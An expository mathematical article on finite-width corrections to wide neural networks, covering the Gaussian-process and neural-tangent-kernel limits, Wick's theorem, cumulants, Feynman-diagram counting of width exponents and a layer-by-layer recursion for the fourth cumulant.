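# Feynman diagrams and finite-width expansions for deep neural networks

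## Random networks, the infinite-width limit and why width matters

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, which training tunes until the function fits a set of examples. In practice training starts from random parameters, so an untrained network is a random function. If every layer contains very many units (neurons), this random function becomes simple, and its values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, and finite-width expansions are a way to calculate how far such networks depart from the Gaussian description. Such an expansion expresses a quantity as its infinite-width value, plus a correction proportional to 1/n, plus a smaller one proportional to 1/n², and so on, where the width n is the number of neurons in each hidden layer. Feynman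 diagrams, which come from particle physics, are a way to keep track of the terms.

### The network and its random start

Most of the calculations concern the fully connected network, in which every neuron in a layer receives a signal from every neuron in the layer before. The input x is a list of n₀ numbers, and it passes through L hidden layers according to

z_i^(1)(x) = b_i^(1) + Σ_j W_ij^(1) x_j

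z_i^(ℓ+1)(x) = b_i^(ℓ+1) + Σ_j W_ij^(ℓ+1) σ(z_j^(ℓ)(x)), for ℓ = 1, …, L.

Here z_i^(ℓ) is the preactivation of neuron i in layer ℓ, the weighted sum to which the neuron applies the activation function σ. Two common choices of σ are the hyperbolic tangent and ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z). W denotes the weights and b the biases. The depth L counts only hidden layers, so the output is z^(L+1), written f(x) when there is a single output.

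Initialisation is the random draw of weights and biases before training. Hanin (2023), in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, uses the convention of most of this literature, in which all parameters are independent Gaussians with mean zero, each bias has variance C_b, and each weight has variance C_W/n, where n is the number of incoming neurons. A preactivation in a deep layer is a sum of n terms, so it would grow with the width if each weight had a fixed variance. Dividing the variance by n keeps the sum of order one at any width.

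An ensemble average, written E[…], is an average over many such draws with the inputs held fixed. The simplest, E[f(x)], is zero for every x, because reversing the sign of all the output weights and the output bias negates f(x) and gives an equally likely network. Any single network still has a nonzero output, so measuring the spread of outputs across networks requires averages of products, such as E[f(x)f(x′)].

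### Why a wide layer is nearly Gaussian

Preactivations in the first hidden layer are exactly Gaussian at any width, because each is a linear combination of Gaussian weights plus a Gaussian bias. They are also independent across neurons, because different neurons share no weights. In the second layer, each preactivation is a bias plus n terms of the form W_ij σ(z_j), each of typical size 1/√n. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small independent terms approaches a Gaussian whatever the distribution of the individual terms, provided their variance is finite.

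Neal (1994) established the result for networks with one hidden layer. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended it to deeper networks by induction. They send the width of one layer to infinity, then the next, so each new layer receives signals from neurons that are already Gaussian and independent. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, proved convergence for layers that widen at the same time. The limit does not depend on Gaussian weights. Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, allows any weight distribution with enough finite moments and bounds the distance between the output's distribution at one input and its Gaussian limit by a constant times 1/√n. For Gaussian weights, ReLU and suitable variances, the bound improves to order L/n.

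The limiting object is a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its mean and its covariance determine it completely. The mean is zero, so everything is in the covariance of a preactivation at two inputs, which is the kernel K. It obeys a recursion from layer to layer:

K^(1)(x, x′) = C_b + C_W (x·x′)/n₀

K^(ℓ+1)(x, x′) = C_b + C_W ⟨σ(u)σ(v)⟩.

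The angle brackets denote an average over two zero-mean Gaussian variables u and v, with variances K^(ℓ)(x, x) and K^(ℓ)(x′, x′) and covariance K^(ℓ)(x, x′). Each step of the recursion computes one number from these three, so a computer can run it to any depth for any pair of inputs without sampling any weights.

For ReLU the Gaussian average has a closed form, which Lee and colleagues take from earlier work by Cho and Saul. Let θ be the angle whose cosine is the correlation between u and v, and set C_b = 0. Then

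K^(ℓ+1)(x, x′) = (C_W/2π) √(K^(ℓ)(x, x) K^(ℓ)(x′, x′)) [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ].

If C_W = 2 and the preactivations of two inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, then θ = π/2, the bracket equals 1, and the new covariance is 1/π, about 0.318. A direct calculation gives the same result. The average of max(0, u) for a standard Gaussian u is 1/√(2π), so by independence the average of the product is 1/(2π), and multiplying by C_W = 2 gives 1/π. Setting θ = 0 gives the new variances, which are still 1 because ReLU halves the average square and C_W = 2 doubles it. A second layer raises the correlation from 0.318 to 0.494, and it keeps rising with depth. The variances stay constant with depth only when C_W = 2, the setting known as criticality for ReLU.

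### Moments, cumulants and Wick's theorem

To measure how far a finite network is from its Gaussian limit, one needs quantities that vanish for every Gaussian. Moments, the ensemble averages of products such as E[z₁z₂z₃z₄], do not, but for a Gaussian they contain nothing beyond the covariances. Wick's theorem, which statisticians know as Isserlis' theorem, gives the recipe for zero-mean Gaussian variables. Arrange the variables into pairs in every possible way, replace each pair by its covariance, multiply the covariances within each arrangement, and add the results. An odd number of variables always leaves one without a partner, and the moment is zero. Four variables allow three pairings:

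E[z₁z₂z₃z₄] = K₁₂K₃₄ + K₁₃K₂₄ + K₁₄K₂₃.

When all four are the same variable with variance K, this gives E[z⁴] = 3K². Six variables can be paired in 15 ways, and 2m variables in (2m − 1)(2m − 3)⋯1 ways. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) derives the theorem by attaching an auxiliary number J to each variable. The average of exp(ΣJ_i z_i) over a Gaussian is exp(½ Σ J_i K_ij J_j). Differentiating once with respect to each J and then setting every J to zero leaves a sum over all pairings, where each term is the product of the covariances of its pairs, with coefficient one.

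A cumulant is the part of a joint moment that lower-order moments do not explain. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the covariance. For variables whose odd moments all vanish, as they do for these networks, the fourth is

κ₄ = E[z₁z₂z₃z₄] − E[z₁z₂]E[z₃z₄] − E[z₁z₃]E[z₂z₄] − E[z₁z₄]E[z₂z₃].

In general, a moment is the sum of the products of the groups' cumulants over every way of dividing its variables into groups. This defines each cumulant in terms of the ones before it. Comparing this rule with Wick's theorem shows that κ₄ and all higher-order cumulants are zero for a Gaussian.

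Coin flips show how cumulants depend on the number of terms in a sum. Let z be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its variance and fourth moment are both 1, so κ₄ = 1 − 3 = −2, which is far from the Gaussian value of zero. If we add n independent flips and divide by √n, the fourth cumulant becomes −2/n, because cumulants of independent variables add, which multiplies −2 by n, and the rescaling divides a fourth-order quantity by n². The sixth cumulant is 16/n² by the same argument.

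Something very similar happens in a network, by a route that is worth seeing because many later calculations rest on it. Hold the activations in the last hidden layer fixed. The output is then linear in the remaining Gaussian weights and bias, so it is exactly Gaussian at any width, with variance

S = C_b + (C_W/n) Σ_j σ(z_j^(L))².

But S varies from one network to the next. Averaging over networks gives E[f²] = E[S] and, by Wick's theorem, E[f⁴] = 3E[S²], so the fourth cumulant of the output is 3(E[S²] − E[S]²), three times the variance of S. Since S contains an average over n nearly independent neurons, its variance is of order 1/n. A finite network's output is therefore a mixture of Gaussians with slightly different variances, and the mixture approaches a single Gaussian as n grows. Hanin proves more generally that, at fixed depth, odd cumulants vanish and an even cumulant of order k is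 at most of order 1/n^(k/2 − 1), so the fourth is at most of order 1/n and the sixth at most of order 1/n².

### Training at infinite width

The kernel K describes networks before training. For training, the central quantity is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), the inner product of the output's parameter gradients at two inputs:

Θ(x, x′) = Σ_μ (∂f(x)/∂θ_μ)(∂f(x′)/∂θ_μ),

where the sum runs over all the parameters θ_μ. Suppose that training minimises half the squared error by gradient flow, which is gradient descent in infinitesimally small steps. The chain rule then gives

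df(x)/dt = −Σ_x′ Θ(x, x′)(f(x′) − y′),

with the sum over training inputs x′ and their targets y′. So Θ(x, x′) sets how far an error at x′ moves the output at x.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced this object and proved that, as the width grows, Θ at initialisation converges to a deterministic function. For smooth activation functions, they also proved that in this limit Θ keeps that value over any fixed length of training, as long as the accumulated training error remains bounded. These results require writing each weight as √(C_W/n) times a parameter of unit variance and training the parameter. This leaves the initial random function unchanged but gives each derivative a factor of 1/√n, which keeps the sum over neurons from growing with the width.

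A network simple enough to solve shows why Θ stays put. Take one hidden layer, no biases, σ(z) = z, C_W = 1 and a single training input x = 1 with target y. Then f = (1/√n) Σ_j v_j u_j, where the u_j are the hidden preactivations and the v_j the output parameters, all standard Gaussians at the start. The definition gives Θ = (1/n) Σ_j (u_j² + v_j²), an average over n neurons, which the law of large numbers pins near 2. Under gradient flow, u_j changes at the rate −(f − y)v_j/√n and v_j at the rate −(f − y)u_j/√n. Each neuron thus moves by an amount of order 1/√n, which is negligible in a wide layer. The n small changes all push the output in the same direction, however, and together they move f by an amount of order one. Inserting the same rates into Θ gives

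dΘ/dt = −4f(f − y)/n,

which vanishes as n goes to infinity. The network can fit its target while its NTK stands still.

The hidden features, meaning the patterns of activity that inputs produce in the hidden layers, therefore do not change in this limit. The lower layers still help to fit the data, although they cannot noticeably alter any one neuron's response. As Jacot and colleagues point out, these layers contribute their own term to the limiting NTK, and in the example above the parameters u_j supply half of the NTK. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (Guillen, Misof and Gerken, 2026) states that only the last layer evolves, which is too strong as a description of the parameters.

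### What the limit misses

With Θ fixed, the training equation is linear, and its solution on the training set, in vector notation, is f(t) = y + e^(−tΘ)(f(0) − y). The training of a finite network has no such explicit formula. However, the architecture and the initialisation determine the similarity measure Θ before any data are used, and training cannot improve it.

Roberts and Yaida regard this as a serious mismatch with practice, because they consider learning useful internal representations essential to deep networks and the limit excludes it. They note that the function a real network learns depends on the training algorithm, but at infinite width it does not. The limit also removes the statistical dependence between neurons in the same layer, which is of order 1/n and which training amplifies when features form.

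The infinite-width limit can still predict well. Lee and colleagues compared Bayesian inference with the limiting Gaussian process against trained fully connected ReLU networks. On 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, the Gaussian process reached 98.75 per cent test accuracy, against 98.64 for the best network. On 45,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, the figures were 55.7 and 53.1 per cent. But convolutional networks were already far more accurate than that on CIFAR-10, so the comparison covers a setting in which feature learning had not helped much. The features are also frozen because of this particular scaling of the weights, and Hanin cites other initialisation schemes whose infinite-width limits do learn features. An expansion in 1/n is another way to recover feature learning, with the advantage that it keeps the initialisation described above and starts from an exactly solvable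 limit.

The parameter 1/n is also practical because it is small for networks with widths in the hundreds or thousands. Each order of the expansion involves only a limited set of unknowns. At infinite width, Roberts and Yaida need only f and its first derivatives with respect to the parameters. For the leading correction, which is proportional to 1/n, they need derivatives only up to the third. Depth is what mainly limits the expansion, because corrections accumulate from layer to layer. The ratio of depth to width, L/n, is therefore a better guide to their size than 1/n alone.

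### What comes from physics

In particle physics, a theory of particles that do not interact is Gaussian, and interactions add small non-Gaussian terms. Physicists use Feynman diagrams to list the resulting corrections. Each diagram stands for one term, and fixed rules turn its lines and vertices into a formula. Yaida (2019), in *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths*, and Banta, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Structures of Neural Network Effective Theories*, apply this method to neural networks by treating the infinitely wide network as the non-interacting theory and finite-width effects as weak interactions.

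Wick's theorem carries over from physics unchanged. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) describes the diagrams in Dyer and Gur-Ari's *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams* (2019) as an encoding of the theorem's pairings. Training requires derivatives with respect to the parameters, which had no counterpart in the original physics, so Dyer and Gur-Ari had to add a treatment of them.

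The main works, in order of date:

- Neal, March 1994
- Dyer and Gur-Ari, September 2019
- Yaida, October 2019
- Roberts and Yaida, with Hanin, June 2021
- Hanin, April 2022, revised January 2023
- Banta and colleagues, May 2023
- Guillen and colleagues, August 2025, in conference proceedings 2026

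## How diagrams count powers of width

A finite-width calculation is about a particular quantity, such as a moment of the output or the rate at which the NTK changes during training. Before computing it, one can find an exponent s such that it is at most of order n^s, where n is the network's width. The exponent shows whether the quantity can survive at infinite width, can enter at first order, or can be left to a later order. With Gaussian weights, one can find s by counting, and Feynman diagrams organise the count.

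### Nine pairings in a linear network

Take again the network with one hidden layer, no biases and σ(z) = z, now with an input x of n₀ numbers. Its output is

f(x) = n^(−1/2) V·Ux = n^(−1/2) Σ_i V_i u_i, with u = Ux.

V is a list of n output weights, and U is a table of n × n₀ input weights. All the weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. This is the same convention as for the NTK, and Dyer and Gur-Ari use it throughout. It gives E[V_i V_j] = δ_ij and E[u_i u_j] = |x|² δ_ij, where δ_ij is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise.

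The fourth moment of the output is

E[f(x)⁴] = n^(−2) Σ_ijkl E[V_i V_j V_k V_l] E[u_i u_j u_k u_l].

Wick's theorem turns each of the two averages into a sum of three pairings, so there are nine combinations. Suppose that the V's pair up as (ij)(kl). If the u's pair up in the same way, the only constraints are i = j and k = l. Two neuron indices remain free to run from 1 to n, and the sum is n². If the u's pair up as (ik)(jl) instead, all four indices must be equal, only one is free, and the sum is n. The pairings agree in three of the nine combinations and differ in six, so

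E[f(x)⁴] = |x|⁴ (3n² + 6n)/n² = |x|⁴ (3 + 6/n).

We can check the formula in two ways. At n = 1 and |x| = 1, the output is a product of two independent standard Gaussians, so its fourth moment is 3 × 3 = 9, which matches the formula. For general n, subtracting the Gaussian value 3|x|⁴ from the fourth moment leaves a fourth cumulant of 6|x|⁴/n. This is three times the variance of S = (1/n) Σ u_i², consistent with the mixture-of-Gaussians argument for the output.

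### Loops

Each of these terms can be drawn as a diagram with four dots, one for each factor f. Every dot has one V line and one U line, and a pairing joins lines of the same type. The diagram has two separate loops of two dots each if the V and U pairings agree, and a single loop through all four dots if they differ. The neuron indices at the two ends of a line must be equal, so all the dots on a loop share one index, and summing over that index gives a factor n. Each dot contributes a factor n^(−1/2) from the definition of f. A diagram with m dots therefore scales as n to the power (number of loops) − m/2. With four dots, this is n⁰ for two loops and n^(−1) for one.

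The sixth moment has 15 × 15 = 225 combinations. Fifteen of them form three loops, 90 form two and 120 form one, which gives

E[f(x)⁶] = |x|⁶ (15 + 90/n + 120/n²).

Diagrams that fall into separate pieces are products of lower-order cumulants, so only the 120 connected diagrams remain in the sixth cumulant, which is 120|x|⁶/n². Here a connected diagram with m dots has one loop and scales as n^(1 − m/2). Hanin's bound on the cumulants of nonlinear networks has the same power of n and also covers derivatives of the output with respect to the input.

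With a second hidden layer, the output is f(x) = n^(−1) V·WUx, where W is an n × n weight matrix, and E[W_ij W_kl] = δ_ik δ_jl equates two pairs of indices. Dyer and Gur-Ari therefore draw each W line as a double line, with one strand for each hidden layer, and count the loops that the strands form. The physicist Gerard 't Hooft introduced this notation in 1974 for the theory of the strong nuclear force. The fourth moment has 27 combinations of pairings, of which three have four loops, twelve have three and twelve have two. Each dot now contributes a factor of 1/n, so the result is |x|⁴ (3 + 12/n + 12/n²).

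At any depth, the exponent of n in a connected diagram with v dots is at most 1 − v/2. In a network with L hidden layers, such a diagram has (L + 1)v/2 lines and divides a surface into faces, one for each loop. Each loop contributes a factor of n and each dot a factor of n^(−L/2), so the exponent is the number of faces minus Lv/2. By Euler's formula for a surface with a boundary, dots minus lines plus faces is at most 1. The diagram therefore has at most 1 + (L − 1)v/2 faces, and subtracting Lv/2 gives the bound.

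### Derivatives as compulsory lines

Quantities that describe training, such as the NTK, contain summed pairs of parameter derivatives. The following identity brings such pairs into the diagrams:

Σ_k (∂V_i/∂V_k)(∂V_j/∂V_k) = δ_ij = E[V_i V_j].

Summing over a pair of derivatives has the same effect as pairing the two weights. The diagram must therefore include a line for that pair, whereas Wick's theorem alone allows every pairing. For the mean NTK of the one-hidden-layer network, the diagram has two dots, and the derivatives require either the V line or the U line between them. The remaining two weights must then join the same dots. Each case gives one loop and contributes x·x′, so E[Θ(x, x′)] = 2 x·x′ at any width.

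### The cluster-graph rule

Dyer and Gur-Ari's general rule makes it unnecessary to draw the diagrams. It applies to what they call correlation functions, which are ensemble averages of a product of m factors. Each factor is f or one of its parameter derivatives, evaluated at some input. Every derivative index must appear exactly twice and is summed over all parameters. m must be even, because otherwise the average is zero, as reversing the sign of V shows.

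The cluster graph of a correlation function has one vertex for each factor and an edge between any two factors that share a derivative index. Its connected pieces are the clusters. If n_e clusters have an even number of vertices and n_o have an odd number, the rule says that the correlation function is at most of order n^s, with

s = n_e + n_o/2 − m/2.

The rule follows from counting the connected pieces of a diagram. Every dot has exactly one V line, and these lines join the dots in pairs, so each piece contains an even number of dots. Factors in the same cluster always end up in the same piece, because the derivatives require lines between them. A cluster of even size can form a piece by itself, but a cluster of odd size has to join at least one other odd cluster. The diagram therefore has at most n_e + n_o/2 pieces. A piece with v dots contributes at most n^(1 − v/2), and multiplying these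 bounds gives the rule.

E[f(x₁)f(x₂)f(x₃)f(x₄)] has no derivatives, so its factors form four clusters of size one. The exponent is s = 4/2 − 4/2 = 0, which agrees with the leading term 3 in the example above. For the mean NTK, the two factors form one even cluster, so s = 1 − 1 = 0.

The time derivative of the NTK is more informative. Under gradient flow on half the squared error, the average of dΘ(x₁, x₂)/dt is minus a sum over training inputs x′ of terms of the form

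Σ_μν E[∂_μ∂_ν f(x₁) ∂_μ f(x₂) ∂_ν f(x′) f(x′)],

together with the same terms with x₁ and x₂ exchanged. Terms that contain the target have only three factors and average to zero. The second derivative shares an index with each of the two first derivatives, so these three factors form one cluster, and f(x′) forms another. With two odd clusters and m = 4, the exponent is 1 − 2 = −1. The solvable network with one training input, where dΘ/dt = −4f(f − y)/n, confirms this: E[f²] = 1 and E[f] = 0 at initialisation, so the average is −4/n. Each further time derivative adds a factor f and an edge to the cluster graph, which never raises s. Dyer and Gur-Ari conclude that the average change in Θ over a fixed training time is of order 1/n, if one may exchange the Taylor series in time with the limit of large width.

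A quantity with a small average can still be large or unpredictable in a single network, so its variance must also be bounded. Squaring the product doubles every cluster, so the variance is at most n^(2s). For the NTK, this bound allows fluctuations of order one. The true variance is smaller, because subtracting the squared mean removes every diagram in which the two copies of Θ are disconnected. Aitken and Gur-Ari (2020), in *On the asymptotics of wide networks with polynomial activations*, extended this argument and obtained a bound of n^(2s − 1) whenever all the clusters are even. In the solvable network, the variance of Θ at initialisation is 4/n.

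### The numerical test

Dyer and Gur-Ari tested the rule on fully connected networks with three hidden layers and random four-dimensional inputs. They repeatedly doubled the width from 128 to 8,192, averaged each quantity over 1,000 initialisations, and fitted a power of n to the averages. In the table, f₁ stands for f(x₁), and repeated indices are summed over all parameters.

| Quantity inside E[…] | n_e, n_o | Bound s | Linear | ReLU | tanh |
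|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ f₂ | 0, 2 | 0 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| f₁ f₂ f₃ f₄ | 0, 4 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| ∂_μf₁ ∂_μf₂ | 1, 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ∂_μ∂_νf₁ ∂_μf₂ ∂_νf₃ f₄ | 0, 2 | −1 | −0.98 | −1.03 | −1.01 |
| ∂_μ∂_ν∂_ρf₁ ∂_μf₂ ∂_νf₃ ∂_ρf₄ | 1, 0 | −1 | −2.01 | −2.01 | −0.98 |
| ∂_μ∂_νf₁ ∂_μf₂ ∂_νf₃ ∂_ρ∂_τf₄ ∂_ρf₅ ∂_τf₆ | 0, 2 | −2 | −2.05 | −2.01 | −1.99 |

The measured exponents match the bound to within a few hundredths, except in the row with a third derivative. The bound there is n^(−1), and tanh networks reach it. Linear and ReLU networks fall off as n^(−2), which is consistent with the rule because it gives only an upper bound. Aitken and Gur-Ari repeated the test with six activation functions and found the same division. In this row, the exponent was about −1 for three smooth nonlinear functions and about −2 for the linear function, ReLU and the piecewise-linear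 "hard" sigmoid.

They traced the difference to repeated derivatives. A linear network is linear in each layer's weights separately, so differentiating twice with respect to the same layer's weights gives zero. With two hidden layers, the three derivatives must act on V, W and U, one each. The compulsory lines then join the first dot to each of the others, and every remaining weight has only one possible partner. The resulting diagram has two loops and four dots, so it scales as n² × n^(−4) = n^(−2). There are six ways to assign the derivatives to the layers, so at x = 1 the total is 6/n². The full diagram includes this restriction on the derivatives and gives the correct exponent, but the cluster graph shows only that the four factors are connected.

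In a network with a smooth nonlinear activation σ, all three derivatives can act on the same first-layer weight. With one hidden layer and input x = 1, these terms sum to 3E[σ‴(u) σ′(u)³]/n for a standard Gaussian u, which is of order 1/n. ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so this contribution disappears.

Smoothness does not guarantee a tight bound, however. When Dyer and Gur-Ari drew the weights from {−1, +1} instead of a Gaussian, the tanh networks also gave −2.02 in the third-derivative row. They do not explain this. The bound held in every case they tried, but how close a network comes to it can depend on the weight distribution as well as on σ.

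### What is proved

Dyer and Gur-Ari conjectured the rule and proved it in three cases. The diagram argument above covers linear networks of any depth. A similar argument covers networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, because each factor f then contains only one sum over neurons. The third case is ReLU networks of any depth when all the inputs are equal. For a single input, though not for different ones, we can treat each neuron's on-off state as a coin flip independent of the weights, and the corresponding linear network then bounds the result.

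Aitken and Gur-Ari proved the rule for polynomial activation functions at any depth. They expanded the network into products of weights and built every Wick pairing one pair at a time. Adding a pair of output weights creates a new connected piece and leaves the power of n unchanged. Adding a pair in a lower layer either keeps the number of pieces the same and does not raise the power of n, or merges two pieces and lowers the power of n by one.

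They suggest that the theorem also applies to functions such as tanh if the Taylor series is cut off at a finite order, but this truncation changes the network. The Taylor series of tanh converges only for |z| < π/2, and a Gaussian preactivation of variance 1 lies outside this range about 12 per cent of the time. For products of outputs without parameter derivatives, Hanin's cumulant bounds cover functions such as tanh because they do not require a polynomial σ. For products with parameter derivatives in deep tanh networks, these papers give only numerical evidence.

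In *On Infinite-Width Hypernetworks*, a study of networks that output the weights of other networks, Littwin, Wolf and colleagues (2020) partly answered the question for deep ReLU networks with different inputs. They Taylor-expanded an ordinary network's output after one gradient step. The term of order r combines one r-th derivative of f with r first derivatives. For piecewise-linear activation functions, they found that this term scales as n^(1 − r), which is n^(−2) at r = 3, as in the table. For odd r, the cluster-graph rule gives only n^((1 − r)/2), half the true exponent, so the rule becomes looser at higher orders.

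Andreassen and Dyer (2020), in *Asymptotics of Wide Convolutional Neural Networks*, extended the rule to convolutional networks, where a layer applies the same small filter at every position of an image and n is the number of channels. A linear convolutional layer with a 3 × 3 filter is a sum of nine fully connected layers, one for each position in the filter. The number of layers in the sum does not depend on n, so the exponents stay the same. The argument also works for skip connections, which add an earlier layer's activations to a later layer, and for averaging over positions. The proof again covers only deep linear networks and networks with one hidden layer and smooth σ, and the rule remains a conjecture for other networks.

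Their measurements for dΘ/dt at initialisation gave exponents between −0.96 and −1.08. The results for the change in Θ over the whole of training were less clear, with exponents between −0.71 and −1.15, each fitted from ten initialisations. Andreassen and Dyer point out that fits which include small widths stray further from −1, and that n often needs to be well above 32. For example, in the linear network with two hidden layers and |x| = 1, the fourth moment exceeds 3 by exactly 12/n + 12/n². The apparent exponent of this excess is −1.15 between n = 4 and n = 8, and −1.006 between n = 128 and n = 256. But small widths cannot explain the value of −0.71, which came from networks with 512 to 4,096 channels. Those networks used max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in a region, and the conjecture does not cover max pooling.

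### Exponents without coefficients

Dyer and Gur-Ari state the method's main limitation, which is that it gives a power of n but not the coefficient. At realistic widths, the coefficient can matter as much as the power. For the activation function σ(z) = z², Aitken and Gur-Ari found that the fourth moment of a network with one hidden layer is 3(9 + 96/n) at x = 1. The rule gives the same power of n for this network and the linear one, but the relative correction is 10.7/n here and 2/n in the linear network. At a width of 100, these corrections are about 11 per cent and 2 per cent. Adding a second hidden layer to the linear network doubles its 1/n term without changing the exponent.

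For the same reason, a test of exponents cannot detect a mistake in a coefficient. Aitken and Gur-Ari give 132/n for the dΘ/dt type of product in the z² network at x = 1. A recount gives 72/n when both derivatives act on U, and 60/n for each of the two orders in which one acts on U and the other on V. The total is 192/n, and the published figure includes only one of the two mixed terms. Both figures scale as n⁻¹, so a log-log plot against width would have the same slope for either.

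Calculations that sum many orders need the coefficients. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* expands the training loss in powers of time, and its predictions at late times depend on how the coefficients change from one order to the next, so its diagrams have to keep them. For the fourth cumulant of a network with one hidden layer and C_W = 1, the missing coefficient is three times the variance of σ(u)² for a Gaussian preactivation u. It depends on the activation function, and computing it takes a Gaussian average as well as a loop count.

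## Calculating the output's statistics layer by layer

In a network with more than one hidden layer, the preactivations that feed the output are neither exactly Gaussian nor independent, so a single Gaussian average no longer gives the coefficient of 1/n. For a polynomial σ, one could expand the whole network in its weights and sum all the pairings, but their number grows quickly with depth. Yaida instead goes through the network one layer at a time and carries forward only the few quantities needed at first order.

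### One layer, given the layer before

The argument that made the output a mixture of Gaussians applies to every layer. If we fix all the weights and biases up to layer ℓ, each preactivation in layer ℓ + 1 is exactly Gaussian, with variance

S^(ℓ+1) = C_b + (C_W/n) Σ_j σ(z_j^(ℓ))².

The neurons of layer ℓ + 1 share no weights, so given S^(ℓ+1) they are independent, each with variance S^(ℓ+1). We can therefore write z_i^(ℓ+1) = √S^(ℓ+1) g_i, where the g_i are independent standard Gaussians. With several inputs, S becomes a covariance matrix S(x, x′), in which σ(z_j(x))σ(z_j(x′)) replaces σ(z_j)².

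The common factor S makes the neurons dependent when we average over the earlier layers too. Two neurons remain uncorrelated, because E[g₁g₂] = 0. But in a network where S happens to be large, both tend to be large in size, and the covariance of their squares is

E[z₁²z₂²] − E[z₁²]E[z₂²] = E[S²] − E[S]².

Let κ₄^(ℓ) denote this quantity for layer ℓ. It is the variance of S^(ℓ) and the joint cumulant of z₁, z₁, z₂, z₂. The fourth cumulant of a single neuron is three times as large, as it was for the output. Hanin uses the same normalisation. His definition attaches the label ℓ to the cumulant of layer ℓ + 1, but his recursion and its starting value require the labelling used here.

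### The recursion for the fourth cumulant

S^(ℓ+1) contains an average over n neurons, and the variance of such an average has n terms from single neurons and n(n − 1) from pairs:

κ₄^(ℓ+1) = (C_W²/n²) [n Var(σ(z₁)²) + n(n − 1) Cov(σ(z₁)², σ(z₂)²)].

The variance in the first term can take its infinite-width value, since the factor in front is already of order 1/n. For the covariance, let g(s) be the average of σ(z)² over a Gaussian z of variance s. Given S^(ℓ), the two neurons are independent and each square σ(z)² has mean g(S^(ℓ)). Their covariance is therefore the variance of g(S^(ℓ)). S^(ℓ) stays close to K^(ℓ), so g is nearly a straight line over the range that matters, and this variance is g′(K)² κ₄^(ℓ) to leading order. The result is

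κ₄^(ℓ+1) = T/n + χ² κ₄^(ℓ), with T = C_W² (⟨σ⁴⟩ − ⟨σ²⟩²) and χ = C_W g′(K).

The angle brackets are Gaussian averages with variance K^(ℓ). T/n is the randomness that layer ℓ adds because it has only n neurons to average over. The other term is the randomness from earlier layers. χ is the susceptibility, the factor by which a layer multiplies a small change in the variance, and it is squared because κ₄ is itself a variance. Hanin writes χ in the equivalent form (C_W/2)⟨(σ²)″⟩. The recursion starts from κ₄^(1) = 0, since S^(1) = C_b + C_W |x|²/n₀ does not depend on the weights.

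For ReLU at C_W = 2 and C_b = 0, half of the Gaussian contributes to each average, so ⟨σ²⟩ = K/2 and ⟨σ⁴⟩ = 3K²/2. This gives T = 4(3/2 − 1/4)K² = 5K². Since g(s) = s/2, χ = 1. One hidden layer gives κ₄^(2) = 5K²/n. With K = 1 and n = 100, S has a standard deviation of about 0.22 from network to network, and the squares of two second-layer neurons have a correlation of about 0.023. This small correlation matters because a layer has almost n² ordered pairs of neurons, and their combined effect on the next layer is as large as that of the n single-neuron terms.

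ReLU also allows an exact check. Because max(0, √S g) = √S max(0, g), each layer multiplies S by an independent random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n. After two hidden layers,

κ₄^(3) = K² [(1 + 5/n)² − 1] = K² (10/n + 25/n²).

The recursion gives 10K²/n. At n = 100 the two values are 0.1025 and 0.1. When C_W = 1, the linear network has T = 2K² and χ = 1. Three times the resulting κ₄ reproduces the 6/n and 12/n that came from counting pairings.

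Yaida derived the recursion to a physicist's standard of rigour, and Hanin proved for a single input that the error is of order 1/n². Yaida also compared the theory with a million random networks at each width, using one MNIST digit as the input and two hidden layers of n and 2n neurons. When widths differ, T is divided by the width of the layer that does the averaging, so κ₄ is 3K²/n for the linear network and 7.5K²/n for ReLU. The predicted output distribution matched the histograms down to about n = 10 for the linear network and n = 30 for ReLU. At those widths κ₄/K² is 0.30 and 0.25, which suggests that this ratio is a better guide than the width to where the first-order theory stops working.

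Banta and colleagues measured κ₄ directly using all the pairs of neurons in a layer, which amounts to computing the layer's mean square (1/n) Σ z_i² in each network and taking its variance over networks. At first order this variance is κ₄ + 2K²/n, because the g_i fluctuate even when S is fixed, so one has to subtract 2K²/n to get κ₄. In the second layer of the ReLU network, the variance is 7K²/n and κ₄ is 5K²/n.

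For several inputs, κ₄ becomes the covariance between S(x₁, x₂) and S(x₃, x₄). The new randomness is

(C_W²/n) (⟨σ₁σ₂σ₃σ₄⟩ − ⟨σ₁σ₂⟩⟨σ₃σ₄⟩),

where σ₁ stands for σ(z(x₁)), and derivatives of each new kernel entry with respect to the old ones replace χ. These averages involve at most four Gaussian variables, so a computer can evaluate them for any σ. In a linear network with two uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, for example, S(x₁, x₂) has mean 0 and variance 1/n after one hidden layer. In a single network of width 100, the two inputs typically acquire a covariance of about 0.1 that the infinite-width kernel does not contain. The practical obstacle is the number of entries, which grows as N⁴/8 for N inputs and exceeds 10¹¹ for a thousand.

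### The correction to the kernel

Finite width can also shift the average of S. Averaging its definition gives E[S^(ℓ+1)] = C_b + C_W E[g(S^(ℓ))], which is exact. Write E[S^(ℓ)] = K^(ℓ) + δ^(ℓ) and expand g to second order:

δ^(ℓ+1) = χ δ^(ℓ) + ½ C_W g″(K) κ₄^(ℓ).

Each layer multiplies the existing shift by χ and adds a new one if g is curved. Since κ₄^(1) = 0, a network with one hidden layer has exactly the infinite-width kernel, whatever the activation function. For linear and ReLU networks, g is a straight line, so the variance at a single input has no correction at any depth. The ReLU covariance between two different inputs depends nonlinearly on the previous layer's kernel, through an angle, so it generally shifts from the second hidden layer on.

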